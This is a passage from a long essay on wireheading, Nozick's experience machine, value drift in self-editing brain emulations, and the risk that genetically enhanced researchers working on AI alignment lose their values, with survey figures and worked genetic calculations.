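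This is close to wireheading without an electrode, but the man could stop. He stayed in each state for about two minutes and then moved to the next. Hagerty and colleagues write that meditators reach the jhanas with less effort over time, whereas a drug user would need larger doses, and that they knew of no reports of withdrawal. But activity in the man's nucleus accumbens fell below its resting level by the fifth jhana, which may mean that he had temporarily used up some of the chemicals involved. The scan also couldn't separate dopamine from opioid activity, so it doesn't show how much of what he felt was liking and how much was wanting.

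Later studies have collected more data but added few people. *Dynamic brain states underlying advanced concentrative absorption meditation* (Treves, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 27 scanning runs, all from one meditator. *The Human Default Consciousness and Its Disruption* covers a group who meditate while leading busy lives, but none of them would claim to have fully mastered the jhanas. The published cases therefore show that at least one person can produce great pleasure at will and then leave that state, but not how years of doing so affected his goals. A meditator who had lost interest in everything else would also be unlikely to volunteer for a scan.

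### One small edit after another

Even if a modest rise in mood is safe, people may not stop there. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala shares the worry behind the "P(WEIRD)" estimate, that technology could remove the limits on how far people change. So far we haven't been able to copy our minds, merge them or rewrite our desires, and he thinks that whatever depended on these limits will disappear with them.

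He illustrates this with a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put RNA from a virus in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a new dish. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat or infect anything, and the strands that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations, a strand of 4,500 units had shrunk to 220.

Sotala imagines a person who finds permanent bliss unappealing. On a bad day they edit their brain to feel slightly better all the time. Bliss then seems less strange, so they make another small edit, and then another. Gandhi's one-per-cent pills work in a similar way, except that nobody has to pay this person to continue.

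The slide depends on happier people finding bliss more attractive, but they may find it less attractive because they have less to gain. Gómez Emilsson writes that people with electrodes feel compelled to use them when they are suffering but can hold off when they feel well. The philosopher J. Taylor, whom Turchin and Denkenberger discuss, likewise cites experiments in which depressed people stimulated themselves only while they were depressed. But the German patient felt fine when he asked his neurologist to make him a little happier, and a few electrode patients can't show what millions of people would do with a safe and cheap method. If Pearce's plan worked through genes fixed before birth, people would at least find it harder to raise their happiness further on a bad evening, but they would never have chosen the original change.

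### When a whole society can wirehead

Turchin and Denkenberger worry about many people using such methods at once. They think wireheading is very unlikely to cause human extinction by itself, because people differ and most prefer a varied life. But it could contribute to the collapse of a civilisation by lowering birth rates and leading people to neglect their health and necessary work.

Societies have mostly coped with alcohol and other drugs, either by banning them or by building customs around milder forms. Turchin and Denkenberger fear a method that spreads too fast for either response. The most dangerous kind would be easy to use and look harmless at first, and its long-term effects would appear only after it had become common. It might also spread as information alone. If millions of people already had brain implants for other purposes, they might need only instructions for changing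 the settings, so there would be no shipments for police to seize.

Turchin and Denkenberger, like Schmidhuber, think that in the long run selection would probably favour people who don't wirehead. But selection can greatly shrink the population. Suppose that 10 people in every 100 resist wireheading, that their children inherit this resistance, and that they have just enough children to replace themselves. The other 90 have half as many children per person. After four generations the 10 resisters still have 10 descendants, while the 90 have about 6. Resisters are now the majority, but the population has fallen by 84 per cent, and too few people might remain to keep hospitals and power stations running.

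These dangers apply mainly to people who stop working and caring for themselves, which Pearce's happier doctor would not do. Turchin and Denkenberger favour "good wireheading", which should be "good enough but not too good" and include the pleasure of solving hard problems. They also suggest upgrading the brain to block unlimited stimulation.

Competition could still threaten her. Gómez Emilsson worries about "pure replicators", minds that don't care how anyone feels, including themselves, and put all their effort into surviving and multiplying. Sotala similarly fears that if people could copy minds, the most productive ones would multiply, even if their lives were nothing but drudgery. If happiness takes any time or energy, minds that go without it have an advantage over happy ones. Gómez Emilsson hopes that happy minds could earn their living by discovering new pleasant states and selling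 them. He admits that this works only while enough customers care about pleasure, and pure replicators wouldn't buy such states.

### The experience machine

The cases of wireheading so far look bad because people do it compulsively, regret it or leave others to suffer. Nozick's experience machine, which Tomasik adapted for his example of the mother, removes most of these problems. Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick’s Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?* quotes Nozick's original 1974 description. You choose your experiences in advance, then float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing that you are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life. Many philosophers thought this refuted hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself.

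Most people refuse the original offer of life in Nozick's experience machine. In Weijers's *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), 66 of 79 first-year students (84 per cent) preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven found that 71 per cent did so when given a shorter version of the scenario, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

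Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He asked students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could unplug. When their real life would be in a maximum-security prison, only 3 of 24 chose reality. De Brigard attributed such answers to status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for things to stay as they are. But the sample was so small that the result is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 3 to 32 per cent. Someone could also value reality a good deal and still prefer the machine to prison.

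In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers tried to remove the bias more carefully, measuring the effect of each step. Removing irrelevant details from Nozick's story changed the answers by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself changed them by another 12, and neutralising the status quo by 12 more. In an earlier version of the test, 75 of 124 students thought the stranger should connect when the status quo was neutral, compared with 45 of 93 when it wasn't. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019), Löhr also notes that some people who refuse the machine would advise a stranger to enter it, and presents evidence that expert philosophers are not immune to such biases.

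Weijers later surveyed Americans online, asking them to ignore the effects on other people and say what would be best for themselves. Of 140 people, 42 per cent said they should accept the machine. In another group of 101, whose scenario added that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, 68 per cent said they should accept.

In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers defends the hedonist reply that people refuse the machine mainly because they dislike change, so their refusal doesn't prove that they value reality above pleasure. The surveys partly support this. If about four in ten people would accept a permanent place, Nozick's story can't be a conclusive argument. But 58 per cent still refused when they had to consider only their own good. The effect of losing family and friends fits either view, because a world without them would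 be lonelier and would also contain less worth caring about.

The online survey may also bear on Sotala's slide. People who had recently felt depressed were more likely to accept the machine, and people who described their lives as flourishing were more likely to refuse it. If this pattern holds up, making people happier might protect them from wireheading. But Weijers warns that he tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, which makes chance findings likely, and the extremely happy respondents didn't fit the pattern.

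### A choice with full information

The experience machine provides an apparent life, full of friends and achievements, while an electrode provides only a feeling. Someone might accept the machine but refuse the electrode, so we can't infer from the surveys how many people would choose to wirehead if they understood it fully.

For some people, that choice might not be a failure. Suppose a retired man has no dependents and has always cared most about how his life feels. He knows the difference between wanting and liking, and has good evidence that the device brings real pleasure. He tries it for a week, spends a year without it so that any craving it caused can fade, and then decides to go back. If hedonism is true, he has chosen well. He may be missing something valuable if it is false, but he still hasn't misunderstood the device or acted against his own aims.

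The doctor's case is different, even for a hedonist. Hedonism says that pleasure is what makes a life good, and her patients' pleasure counts as much as hers. If she spent ten years in bliss while a disease she might have cured kept killing people, a hedonist who added up everyone's happiness could still tell her to go back to work. The Dalai Lama, whom Pearce quotes, told a congress of neuroscientists in 2005 that he would be the first patient if an electrode could safely free him from negative emotions without impairing his intelligence and critical mind. The doctor would also need the electrode to leave her able to be troubled when a patient dies.

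## Brain emulations that edit themselves

If a surgeon puts an electrode into the doctor's reward circuits, no unaltered version of her remains to judge the effects. An emulated doctor could save a copy of herself first, run an altered version for a month, and restart the saved copy if the month went badly. This would let her undo mistakes that would be permanent for a surgical patient, and change herself faster and further than any such patient could.

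### Copying, pausing and testing

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024) lists the advantages of running a brain as software. It could run faster and use more hardware than fits in a skull. Its operators could read every internal step, or test two versions of a component side by side. At 100 times normal speed, a year of experience would take less than four days. The doctor could go through ten upgrades in about five weeks, with a year to get used to each, but her friends would hardly see her between upgrades.

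Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines experiments on thousands or millions of copies of a brain emulation. Experimenters would train each copy differently, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. They could also alter the software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most of these alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make them more productive. These experiments would be horrifying if emulations can suffer.

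Such a contest could make a rare change in values common. Suppose that ten of 1,000 altered copies of the doctor lose interest in their patients, stop visiting the ward, and so finish twice as much research. If none of the other 990 can match that, the best researcher will be one of the ten indifferent doctors, even though a random alteration had only a 1 per cent chance of producing one.

### Emulation in 2026

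Nobody can do any of this yet. Google and its partners have mapped the whole central nervous system of a male fruit fly, which has more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. The largest piece of human brain mapped in similar detail is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

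Scientists can already simulate a network as large as a human brain, but not a copy of any particular person's brain. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 project at Fudan University in China that simulated 86 billion neurons at 1/120 of normal speed. The team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan about a million times too coarse to show single cells. Stanford announced a "digital twin" of the human brain in November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), this will be an AI model trained on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, rather than an emulation. Asimov Press expects a true human emulation within the next few decades, as does the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

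### Why one change might upset the rest

In a 2009 essay, Yudkowsky argued that even a perfect copy of a brain would be hard to improve. Each part of the brain evolved alongside the others and works properly only while the others behave as usual. This arrangement has been tested over billions of lives, but only within the range of brains people have had, and he expected brains outside that range to malfunction. As evidence that the range is narrow, he cited psychosis, which may result from a slight imbalance in the brain's chemical messengers.

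His main example is Williams syndrome, in which a piece of chromosome 7 is missing. Children with the syndrome are extremely sociable and lack the usual fear of strangers. They struggle with puzzles about shapes, and some never learn basic arithmetic, but they often speak early and in complex sentences. Yudkowsky takes his explanation from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. The back of the cortex is smaller than usual, while the frontal lobes are close to normal size, so signals from the frontal lobes that direct attention to people and speech meet less competition from other areas. If this is right, someone who enlarged their frontal lobes to plan better might change the same balance and become more trusting or more dependent on company, even if they never edited a motive directly.

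Deacon's explanation is only a hypothesis. It includes the claim that children with the syndrome become good at talking because they practise so much. A reader of the essay asked how practice could explain a small child's lack of fear. The missing genes also affect development from the start, so the syndrome is an imperfect guide to editing an adult. It does show that abilities and social motives can change together.

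Yudkowsky worried most about long series of changes, because each new change has to work with all the earlier ones. This could quickly become a problem. Suppose, for illustration, that each change has a 2 per cent chance of failing by itself, and each pair of changes has a 2 per cent chance of clashing, independently of the others.

| Changes | Pairs of changes | Chance that none fails by itself | Chance that no pair clashes |
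|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 90% | 82% |
| 10 | 45 | 82% | 40% |
| 20 | 190 | 67% | 2% |

Testing each change separately would catch the failures in the third column and miss the clashes in the fourth.

Some upgrades might be safe. Benson-Tilsen discusses "Algernon's law", which holds that if evolution could have made a change to the brain and didn't, the change probably wouldn't have helped people leave descendants. But an emulation could use unlimited electricity and mechanical cooling, which weren't available to evolution, so a change that needed too much energy for a hunter-gatherer might have no serious drawback in a computer.

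Yudkowsky also thought improvement was possible. He thought a well-designed AI might change one part of a brain while adjusting everything that depended on it. A person without such help would have to work by trial and error, and would sometimes go mad or die and have to be replaced from a backup. He warned that some kinds of madness might take a long time to appear. A person's emotional balance, and their goals with it, might also shift a little with each edit, too slowly for them to notice.

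### A copy with the wrong motives

An emulated doctor might have lost some of the original doctor's values before she edited anything. Benson-Tilsen considers value drift much more likely with emulation than with methods that modify a working human brain, partly because of the structures beneath the cortex. These structures, which include the hypothalamus, where some of Olds's rats never seemed to get enough current, carry much of a person's motivation. They are also more physically varied than the cortex, so modeling them accurately would take much more work.

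Benson-Tilsen's other reason is that builders would copy as much of the brain as they could, then fill in what they couldn't measure with whatever made the emulation work. In an ordinary person, growing up among other people shapes the details that builders would have to fill in this way.

Current brain models have gaps in the areas that worry Benson-Tilsen. Eon Systems acknowledges in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) that its fly largely lacks internal states, learning and hormonal changes. A real fly reacts differently to sugar when it is hungry. Zanichelli and colleagues note that most brain models still omit neuromodulation, the action of chemicals such as dopamine that adjust whole circuits at once. Current models are therefore weakest on the chemistry that makes an animal want one thing more than another, though later models may include it.

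The fly also shows that a model can behave correctly for the wrong reasons. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that Eon's brain model only chooses among commands such as "walk forward" and "groom", which controllers already built into the virtual body carry out. A short script that made the fly groom when dusty, feed when it touched sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video.

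An emulated doctor could pass her tests in a similar way. Suppose the original works ten hours a day, eight out of concern for her patients and two out of ambition. The builders can't measure either motive, so they adjust the settings until the emulation also works ten hours. The emulation could end up working three hours out of concern and seven out of ambition. Her colleagues wouldn't notice the difference until a patient needed help that did nothing for her career.

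Readers of the article about the fly disagreed about how much such errors would matter. One argued that brains tolerate noise, and that artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete connections or round off their numbers. Another replied that the errors from those changes mostly cancel out, whereas a tiny dose of LSD changes a person's whole mind because it disturbs the same signals everywhere. The first reader pointed out that LSD visibly affects even a few neurons in a dish, so builders could check their simulated neurons against real ones. This seems a good way to find errors in how simulated neurons respond to a known chemical, but it's harder to see how it could help determine how much the doctor should care about her patients.

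### Little improvement, or drift

*3. Uploading* argues that an accurate emulation would have all the desires of its original, and would be as upset as anyone at being treated as a slave. But the essay also warns that having human desires is very different from caring about other people, and gives Joseph Stalin as an example. If many emulations raced to enhance themselves, a ruthless winner could dominate the rest without any change in its own values.

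Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, doubts that an emulation could become much more intelligent without its values changing. He argues that we can't hold something constant if we don't understand it, and that we have no good theory of what people would want on reflection. Emulations would therefore have to either stay almost as they were or improve and let their values drift. Those that improved might eventually become wise enough to stop the drift, but by then their values would no longer be human. Nesov expects the losses to accumulate, because a mind whose values have drifted has no reason to restore the old ones.

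Another participant in that discussion replied that human preferences have always changed, and few people regret it. The participant argued that emulation is better than predicting what wiser people would want, because we could make people wiser and see what they want, and a large and varied population could correct individuals who went astray. The participant admitted that the result might be horrendous, but complained that Nesov had not indicated how likely that was. The complaint is fair, though nobody else in the discussion could estimate the likelihood either.

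Nesov's choice between little improvement and drift also leaves out gains that need no editing. A hundred copies of the doctor, each running 100 times faster than a human brain, could do an enormous amount of research without editing any of the connections recorded in the scan. Nesov accepts that emulations could help as faster researchers, though he worries that they would also speed up dangerous work. Running faster could still change her values, since she might live for decades while the people she loves live for months. But this would be the ordinary kind of change that comes from experience and isolation, and she could limit it by slowing down to spend time with them.

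The economist Robin Hanson is less worried than Nesov that new technology will make drift much worse. He thinks culture already lets humans hold an extremely wide range of values. Emulations would inherit this plasticity, and direct changes to their brains might add to it. A critic replied that human biology limits how far culture can move, but an emulation able to rewrite its equivalent of biology might escape that limit.

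### What competition would do

An emulation that would rather not edit itself may have to do so to compete. Shulman expects firms to copy good workers until wages barely cover the cost of running them. A slightly more productive group of emulations could then outbid the others for computers. He warns that this competition could force almost everyone to adopt changes that raise output, even at some risk of insanity or altered values.

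Suppose each edit raises an emulation's output by 5 per cent and has a 1 per cent chance of changing its values. After 50 edits, its output is more than 11 times as high, and the chance that its values are unchanged is about 61 per cent. Few people would accept a 39 per cent risk all at once. But long before the fiftieth edit, an emulation that refused all edits would have been outcompeted by those that accepted them.

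Competition might at least discourage wireheading. In *Embracing competitive developments*, Koene (2011) expects, like Schmidhuber, that the minds that last will be those whose rewards are directed at survival. An emulated doctor who pressed a switch all day would soon run out of money for computer time. But the doctor who stopped caring about her patients could still pay for it, and might do better than before.

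Shulman proposes limiting drift by regularly replacing working emulations with fresh copies. Testers would examine an emulation thoroughly, save it in a state they trusted, and run each copy only briefly. The copies would agree in advance to be deleted before their values could diverge. If a new copy of the doctor were started from the saved state every morning and deleted every night, then even after ten years no working copy would have run for more than a day since the save.

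She would also have learned nothing in ten years, except what each copy could write down for the next. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson similarly argues that short-lived copies would innovate much less, and that it may be hard to merge the skills of copies that had adapted to different jobs. He also expects differences in values to be expensive to detect. He thinks most of the cooperation Shulman wants could come from contracts, property rights and trade, which don't require everyone to want the same things. Hanson seems right about cooperation, but a contract can't make the doctor keep loving her patients.

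Replacement would also preserve bad values. Shulman points out that a government could staff its army and police with loyal copies and use them to defend a liberal constitution or to maintain a permanent tyranny.

### Small changes

A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an essay about people who enhance their brains with implants, proposes several precautions for a mind that improves itself. One is to change or replace small parts one at a time, so that each new version keeps most of the old one's structure. If a doctor becomes cruel the day after an edit to her mind, she or her colleagues will know which edit to undo.

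Copying would also make small changes easier to detect. Suppose a test scores the doctor's concern for patients out of 100, but the score typically varies by 3 points from day to day. If an edit lowers her concern by 1 point, one test before and one after will probably miss it. Unlike a biological person, an emulation could put 400 copies of each version through 400 different days and average the scores. The typical error in each average would fall to 3/√400, or 0.15 points, so the 1-point loss would stand out.

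Averaging test results doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. For example, the ambitious emulation would score well on any test that counted the hours she worked. Edits that pass when tested separately can also conflict later, and many losses that are each too small to matter can add up, as in the Gandhi example.

A fault that appears late is especially hard to fix. Suppose the doctor makes one edit a month, and one of them causes a paranoia that takes two years to develop. By then, about two dozen later edits depend on a brain that includes the faulty one. She could try to remove the faulty edit and keep the later ones, or go back to the last good copy and lose two years of her life. Running a test copy 100 times faster than herself would reveal the paranoia in about a week. But if she already runs as fast as the hardware allows, the test copy can't get ahead of her. The test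 copy must also encounter whatever triggers the fault. If the trigger is real power over other people, a simulated hospital may not provide it.

### An earlier copy with the power to reverse

The same comment recommends leaving a previous version behind to examine the new one and undo the change if necessary. The indifferent doctor would never ask for help, but the doctor's earlier version could undo the change without being asked.

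The earlier copy has to stay as she was. If she runs continuously, years of supervising a cleverer version of herself will change her too. If she stays paused and wakes only to give a verdict, she will not remember her previous verdicts. She would then need records to notice a slow trend, and the upgraded doctor may be the one who keeps them.

The earlier copy may also be unable to understand the successor she is judging. Suppose the upgraded doctor wants to stop working on Huntington's disease and start a project whose value depends on mathematics that no ordinary human brain can follow. The earlier copy can't tell whether this is a discovery or an excuse. She can forbid whatever she can't follow, which gives up much of the benefit of becoming more intelligent, or she can trust her successor and no longer provide a check.

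The comment suggests that a very old version could advise an intermediate one, which would understand the newest version better. Each judge would then face a smaller gap in ability, but the intermediate version might already have drifted in the same direction as the newest. The writer also stresses that the new version must be honest with its evaluator. That is a lot to ask of someone who may be restored to an earlier state and may regard this as death. The earlier copy could inspect the emulation's software for signs of lying, but she would need to understand the software.

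The essay is more hopeful, arguing that people who become more intelligent will also understand their own motives better, and so be better at keeping their values stable. Better self-knowledge would help someone who still wanted to keep those values, though it didn't save the woman with the thalamic electrode. It would give the indifferent doctor no reason to change back.

### A vote among versions

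Voting, which the comment mentions only briefly, could catch a fault that affects one version and spares the others. Suppose five versions of the doctor each had a different edit, and each has a 10 per cent chance of having gone wrong. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least three have gone wrong is less than 1 per cent. But the versions may all go wrong together if they received the same bad edit or run on software with the same mistake in its model of dopamine. If their faults always occur together, the chance of a bad majority is still 10 per cent, and the versions may vote unanimously even when all of them are faulty.

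The result also depends on who counts as a voter. Suppose the doctor keeps every version of herself, gives each one vote, and becomes indifferent at the sixth upgrade. The original and the first five upgraded versions can outvote the indifferent ones at first, but after the twelfth upgrade, seven versions are indifferent and only six care. A version that wanted to win sooner could copy itself. *3. Uploading* proposes that all copies of one person should share a single vote in society. That would stop her from gaining extra votes in an election by copying herself, but it wouldn't settle which version should cast the vote. Giving the original a veto would bring back the problem that she can't understand what she is judging.

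Shulman suggests forming teams from copies of different people. In his example, two groups of emulations that distrust each other enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams. Any member could alert the outside world, and the teams would regularly return to saved states. Members copied from different people are less likely to share the same weaknesses, though they might still share errors in the software they run on. Checking for treaty violations would also be easier than checking for drift, because a treaty can specify which weapons or experiments it forbids.

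The commenter doubts that any fixed set of rules would be enough, and thinks some version of the mind must be able to rewrite the safeguards as it learns, or they would become a useless formality. But a version that has drifted might then weaken the rules meant to catch it, and sincerely believe it had improved them.

These difficulties make the choice of whom to copy first more important. Shulman recommends selecting and testing early emulations for benevolence, before competition has had time to change them. The comment suggests looking for people who have kept promises at great cost to themselves when they expected no reward. Such a record would be good evidence about the person scanned, but the emulation would still need an accurate copy of whatever made that person keep their word, and would have to avoid editing it away.

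## Making human researchers more intelligent

Some supporters of enhancement hope to create researchers intelligent enough to solve the alignment problem, which is the task of building an advanced AI whose goals don't lead it to harm us, even if it is far more capable than any person. If the researchers' values drifted during their enhancement, they might build the new values into the AI, which could then harm everybody.

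### Yudkowsky and Soares's case

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another part of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the alignment problem is solvable but beyond today's researchers. They compare the field to alchemy. Alchemists kept believing they knew how to turn lead into gold when they didn't, though knowing ought to feel different from merely believing. Scientists still cling to favourite theories until experiments have refuted them many times. They can usually recover from such mistakes, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a failed attempt at superintelligent AI would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it.

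Many AI researchers would like AIs to do this work. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human researchers can't solve would already be dangerous, and that people couldn't check its answer. They would rather have the work done by humans a step or two smarter than Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Such people would still make mistakes, but they might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't.

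Yudkowsky and Soares expect no major "human alignment" problem, because enhanced researchers would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as other people. The researchers would only need enough intelligence to design a safe AI, so they wouldn't have to stay sane while their minds grew millions of times larger. Any group can still include people who pursue their own interests, and this matters more when the group is building a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is manageable if the researchers are visibly altruistic from the start, become more intelligent slowly, and work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. They consider it reasonable to worry about a power grab. They also insist that AI companies must stop first, because even enhanced researchers would need years or decades and couldn't win a race.

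A human brain is weaker protection than this implies. The Parkinson's patients who began to gamble also had human brains and emotions. Yudkowsky himself warned in 2009 that evolved brains are hard to improve without upsetting something. The argument therefore depends heavily on the enhancement being modest and slow.

Critics also object that anyone who could make a mind much more intelligent while preserving its values would already have solved much of the alignment problem. But an AI's designers have to give it good values, whereas an enhanced person already has some and only needs to keep them. That task is easier, though the doctor failed at it.

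### What each method might do to values

Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a target of many people with intelligence 7 standard deviations above average. A standard deviation measures how widely people differ, and on an IQ test it is 15 points. About one person in 740 is 3 standard deviations above average, or at IQ 145. Only about one in a trillion would be 7 above, so probably nobody alive is. Benson-Tilsen doesn't aim higher because every further change to the process that creates humans adds risk.

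He scored the methods for value drift, among other things, in a table of what he calls "made-up numbers", and emulation came out worst. We can get some idea of the danger of the other methods from how each would work.

| Method | Possible gain | How it might change values |
|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | Not limited by the size of the skull | Errors in the copy, then further edits |
| Editing genes in an adult's brain | 2 to 3 standard deviations at best | Side effects on motives the person already has |
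| Choosing or editing genes before birth | The largest of the biological methods | The same genes may affect temperament |
| Chemicals that restore childlike learning | Unknown | Values learned in childhood might become easier to change |
| Electrodes linking brain areas, or two brains | Unknown | New signals might reach circuits for motivation |
| Transplanting neurons | Unknown | The new cells might connect in the wrong places |
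| Better software, habits of thought and institutions | Small so far | Little direct effect on the brain |

All of these except emulation start with a working human being, who has had a childhood, has a body and feels some distress when others suffer. The size of the skull limits how far most of these methods can go. Doctors could also add connections or transplanted cells a few at a time and watch what happened, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's condition that enhancement be slow.

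Several methods are far from ready. Linking brain areas would probably take more than a million connections to make a large difference. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000 and kill more neurons than they record. Benson-Tilsen dismisses drugs meant to improve thinking as too weak to matter here. He is confident only about changing genes before birth.

That method relies on polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Benson-Tilsen cites scores that explain about 12 per cent of the differences in IQ, which means score and IQ have a correlation of about 0.35 (√0.12). Raising a child's score by 10 standard deviations would therefore raise expected IQ by roughly 3.5 standard deviations, or about 50 points. That is half of his target, so to reach it, the parents would have to start well above average or the scores would have to improve.

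Forecasts of when editing many genes in human embryos will become feasible differ widely. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, predict that it will happen within three decades. A more optimistic estimate, from an online discussion, is five to ten years with several hundred million dollars of funding. In either case, the children would have to grow up before they could work as researchers.

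The method also conflicts with one of Yudkowsky and Soares's conditions, because altruism can't be observed in an embryo. An institution could wait until the enhanced children were adults and hire only the altruistic ones, but the others could still work for somebody else. Benson-Tilsen also doesn't expect society to limit enhancement to good people. He thinks trying to do so would be wrong and mostly impractical.

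### Why evolution hadn't already done it

Algernon's law implies that any easy improvement to the brain must either have a hidden drawback or have been out of evolution's reach. The law still allows for changes whose drawbacks, such as a higher demand for energy, no longer matter.

Benson-Tilsen lists other ways around the law. Parents who select embryos can apply much stronger pressure than natural selection, which removes slightly harmful mutations slowly while new ones keep appearing. Evolution may even have begun to select against intelligence beyond some point. And people might accept costs that natural selection would penalize, such as having fewer children.

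This last exception is worrying because the hidden drawback might be a change in motives. Natural selection would probably have removed a mutation that made people brilliant at mathematics but indifferent to their own children, since neglected children often die, but a clinic that chose embryos by predicted test scores would bring it back.

Changes that go beyond normal human variation are riskier still. One participant in a discussion of these methods described experiments that made the stem cells in mouse brains divide more often. The mice grew bigger but badly organised brains, and became unusually aggressive and antisocial. This is a good reason to prefer combinations of variants that many healthy people already carry. Even then, a combination that took someone 15 standard deviations above average in intelligence could have effects more like those in the mice than like anything seen in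 living people.

### How choosing for intelligence could change temperament

Most genetic variants that affect the brain affect more than one trait, which geneticists call pleiotropy. As Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025) explain in *Personality Genomics*, this can happen because two traits share some biology or because one trait influences the other. A genetic correlation measures the overlap on a scale from −1 to 1. It is positive if variants that raise one trait tend to raise the other.

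The expected side effect of selection is

shift = G × r × √h²

G is the genetic gain in intelligence, r is the genetic correlation, and h² is the heritability of the other trait, the share of the differences between people that comes from their genes. Suppose G is 3 standard deviations, r is 0.2 and h² is 0.4. The genetic part of the other trait then moves by 3 × 0.2, or 0.6 of its own standard deviation. Because genes account for only part of the differences between people, the trait itself moves by 0.6 × √0.4, or about 0.38 standard deviations.

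A shift of this size is hard to notice in one person, because it moves someone who would have been average on the trait only to about the 65th percentile. But it makes extreme cases much more common. If the trait were coldness towards others, the share of people colder than 98 per cent of today's population would rise from 2 per cent to nearly 5 per cent. A team of a hundred enhanced researchers would have about five people that cold, any of whom might be good at hiding it.

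*Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors* (De la Fuente, Londoño-Correa and Tucker-Drob, 2025) estimated how strongly the genetics of general intelligence overlap with those of other traits. Its measure of intelligence was based on seven tests taken by volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study.

| Trait | Genetic correlation with intelligence |
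|---|---|
| Openness to experience | 0.02 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.12 |
| Ever having smoked | −0.13 |
| Loneliness | −0.15 |
| Bipolar disorder | −0.25 |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) | −0.28 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.39 |

These figures are mostly reassuring. Parents who chose for general intelligence would tend to lower their children's risk of mental illness slightly, and perhaps make them less likely to smoke. Conscientiousness (being organised and responsible) would fall a little, by about 0.23 standard deviations for the same genetic gain of 3 standard deviations, assuming a heritability of 0.4.

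But the results depend on which kind of intelligence the parents choose. *Crystallized and fluid cognitive abilities have different genetic associations with neuropsychiatric disorders* (Londono-Correa, de la Fuente and colleagues, 2025) separated reasoning about new problems from knowledge such as vocabulary. Openness, which includes curiosity and imagination, had a genetic correlation of 0.47 with the part of knowledge that reasoning and speed didn't explain, and almost none with reasoning. By the formula above, a large gain in that part of knowledge would raise openness by about 0.9 standard deviations. Variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder were associated with worse reasoning but slightly better knowledge.

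A similar problem arises when a company uses years of schooling as a stand-in for intelligence because schooling is easier to measure. Demange (2021) attributed 57 per cent of the genetic differences in schooling to factors other than cognitive test performance. According to Columbia Public Health's *Noncognitive Skills—Distinct from Cognitive Abilities—Are Important to Success*, the genes behind these other factors are associated with more willingness to wait for a reward and fewer habits that damage health, but also with more tolerance of risk. Choosing embryos by a schooling score might therefore produce more patient adults than choosing by intelligence alone, even though the parents didn't ask for patience.

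### Kindness is harder to select for

Neither set of correlations includes agreeableness, the personality trait that covers compassion, respect and trust. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on this trait more than on any other in the table. Schwaba and Nivard add in their review that the genetics of agreeableness vary more between groups of people than those of the other main personality traits. A correlation measured in one country might therefore be a poor guide to the correlation in another.

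Parents could also select for kindness to try to protect it, but the genetic scores for it are weak predictors. In *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits*, polygenic scores explained only 1 to 3 per cent of the differences in each trait, and 3 per cent for agreeableness. Siblings share about half of this genetic variation, so choosing the embryo with the highest agreeableness score from a group of ten would raise the trait by only about 0.19 standard deviations. That is half of what is needed to cancel the shift in the earlier example. Parents would also give up most of the chance to select that embryo for intelligence.

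Better data should help. *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026) combined data from 46 groups of participants, with up to 1.14 million people for a single trait. But common genetic variants account for about 10 per cent of the differences in personality. Even with a perfect score based on them, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise agreeableness by only about 0.34 standard deviations.

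The larger worry is about traits that nobody can measure. The person who started the online discussion *People who want genius superbabies* feared that choosing genes for IQ could produce people with "amazing test scores but terrible vibes". Enhancement might dull their taste, emotions or moral intuitions in ways that no test would show.

One reply was that selection, unlike editing, produces a genome that could have occurred naturally, so we can look at living people with very high scores to see what they are like. This is a good suggestion, and faster than waiting for a generation to grow up. It works less well for scores so high that few living people have them.

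Another reply was that there are many ways to reach the same IQ. Suppose IQ depended on 10,000 coin flips, each adding a little if it came up heads, and scientists had identified 1,000 of the coins. The standard deviation would be 50 heads. An average person would have about 500 tails among the identified coins, and turning over any 150 of those would add 3 standard deviations. There are an astronomical number of ways to pick 150 coins from 500, so designers could avoid the coins known to affect temperament. They would still have to turn over some coins whose other effects they didn't know.

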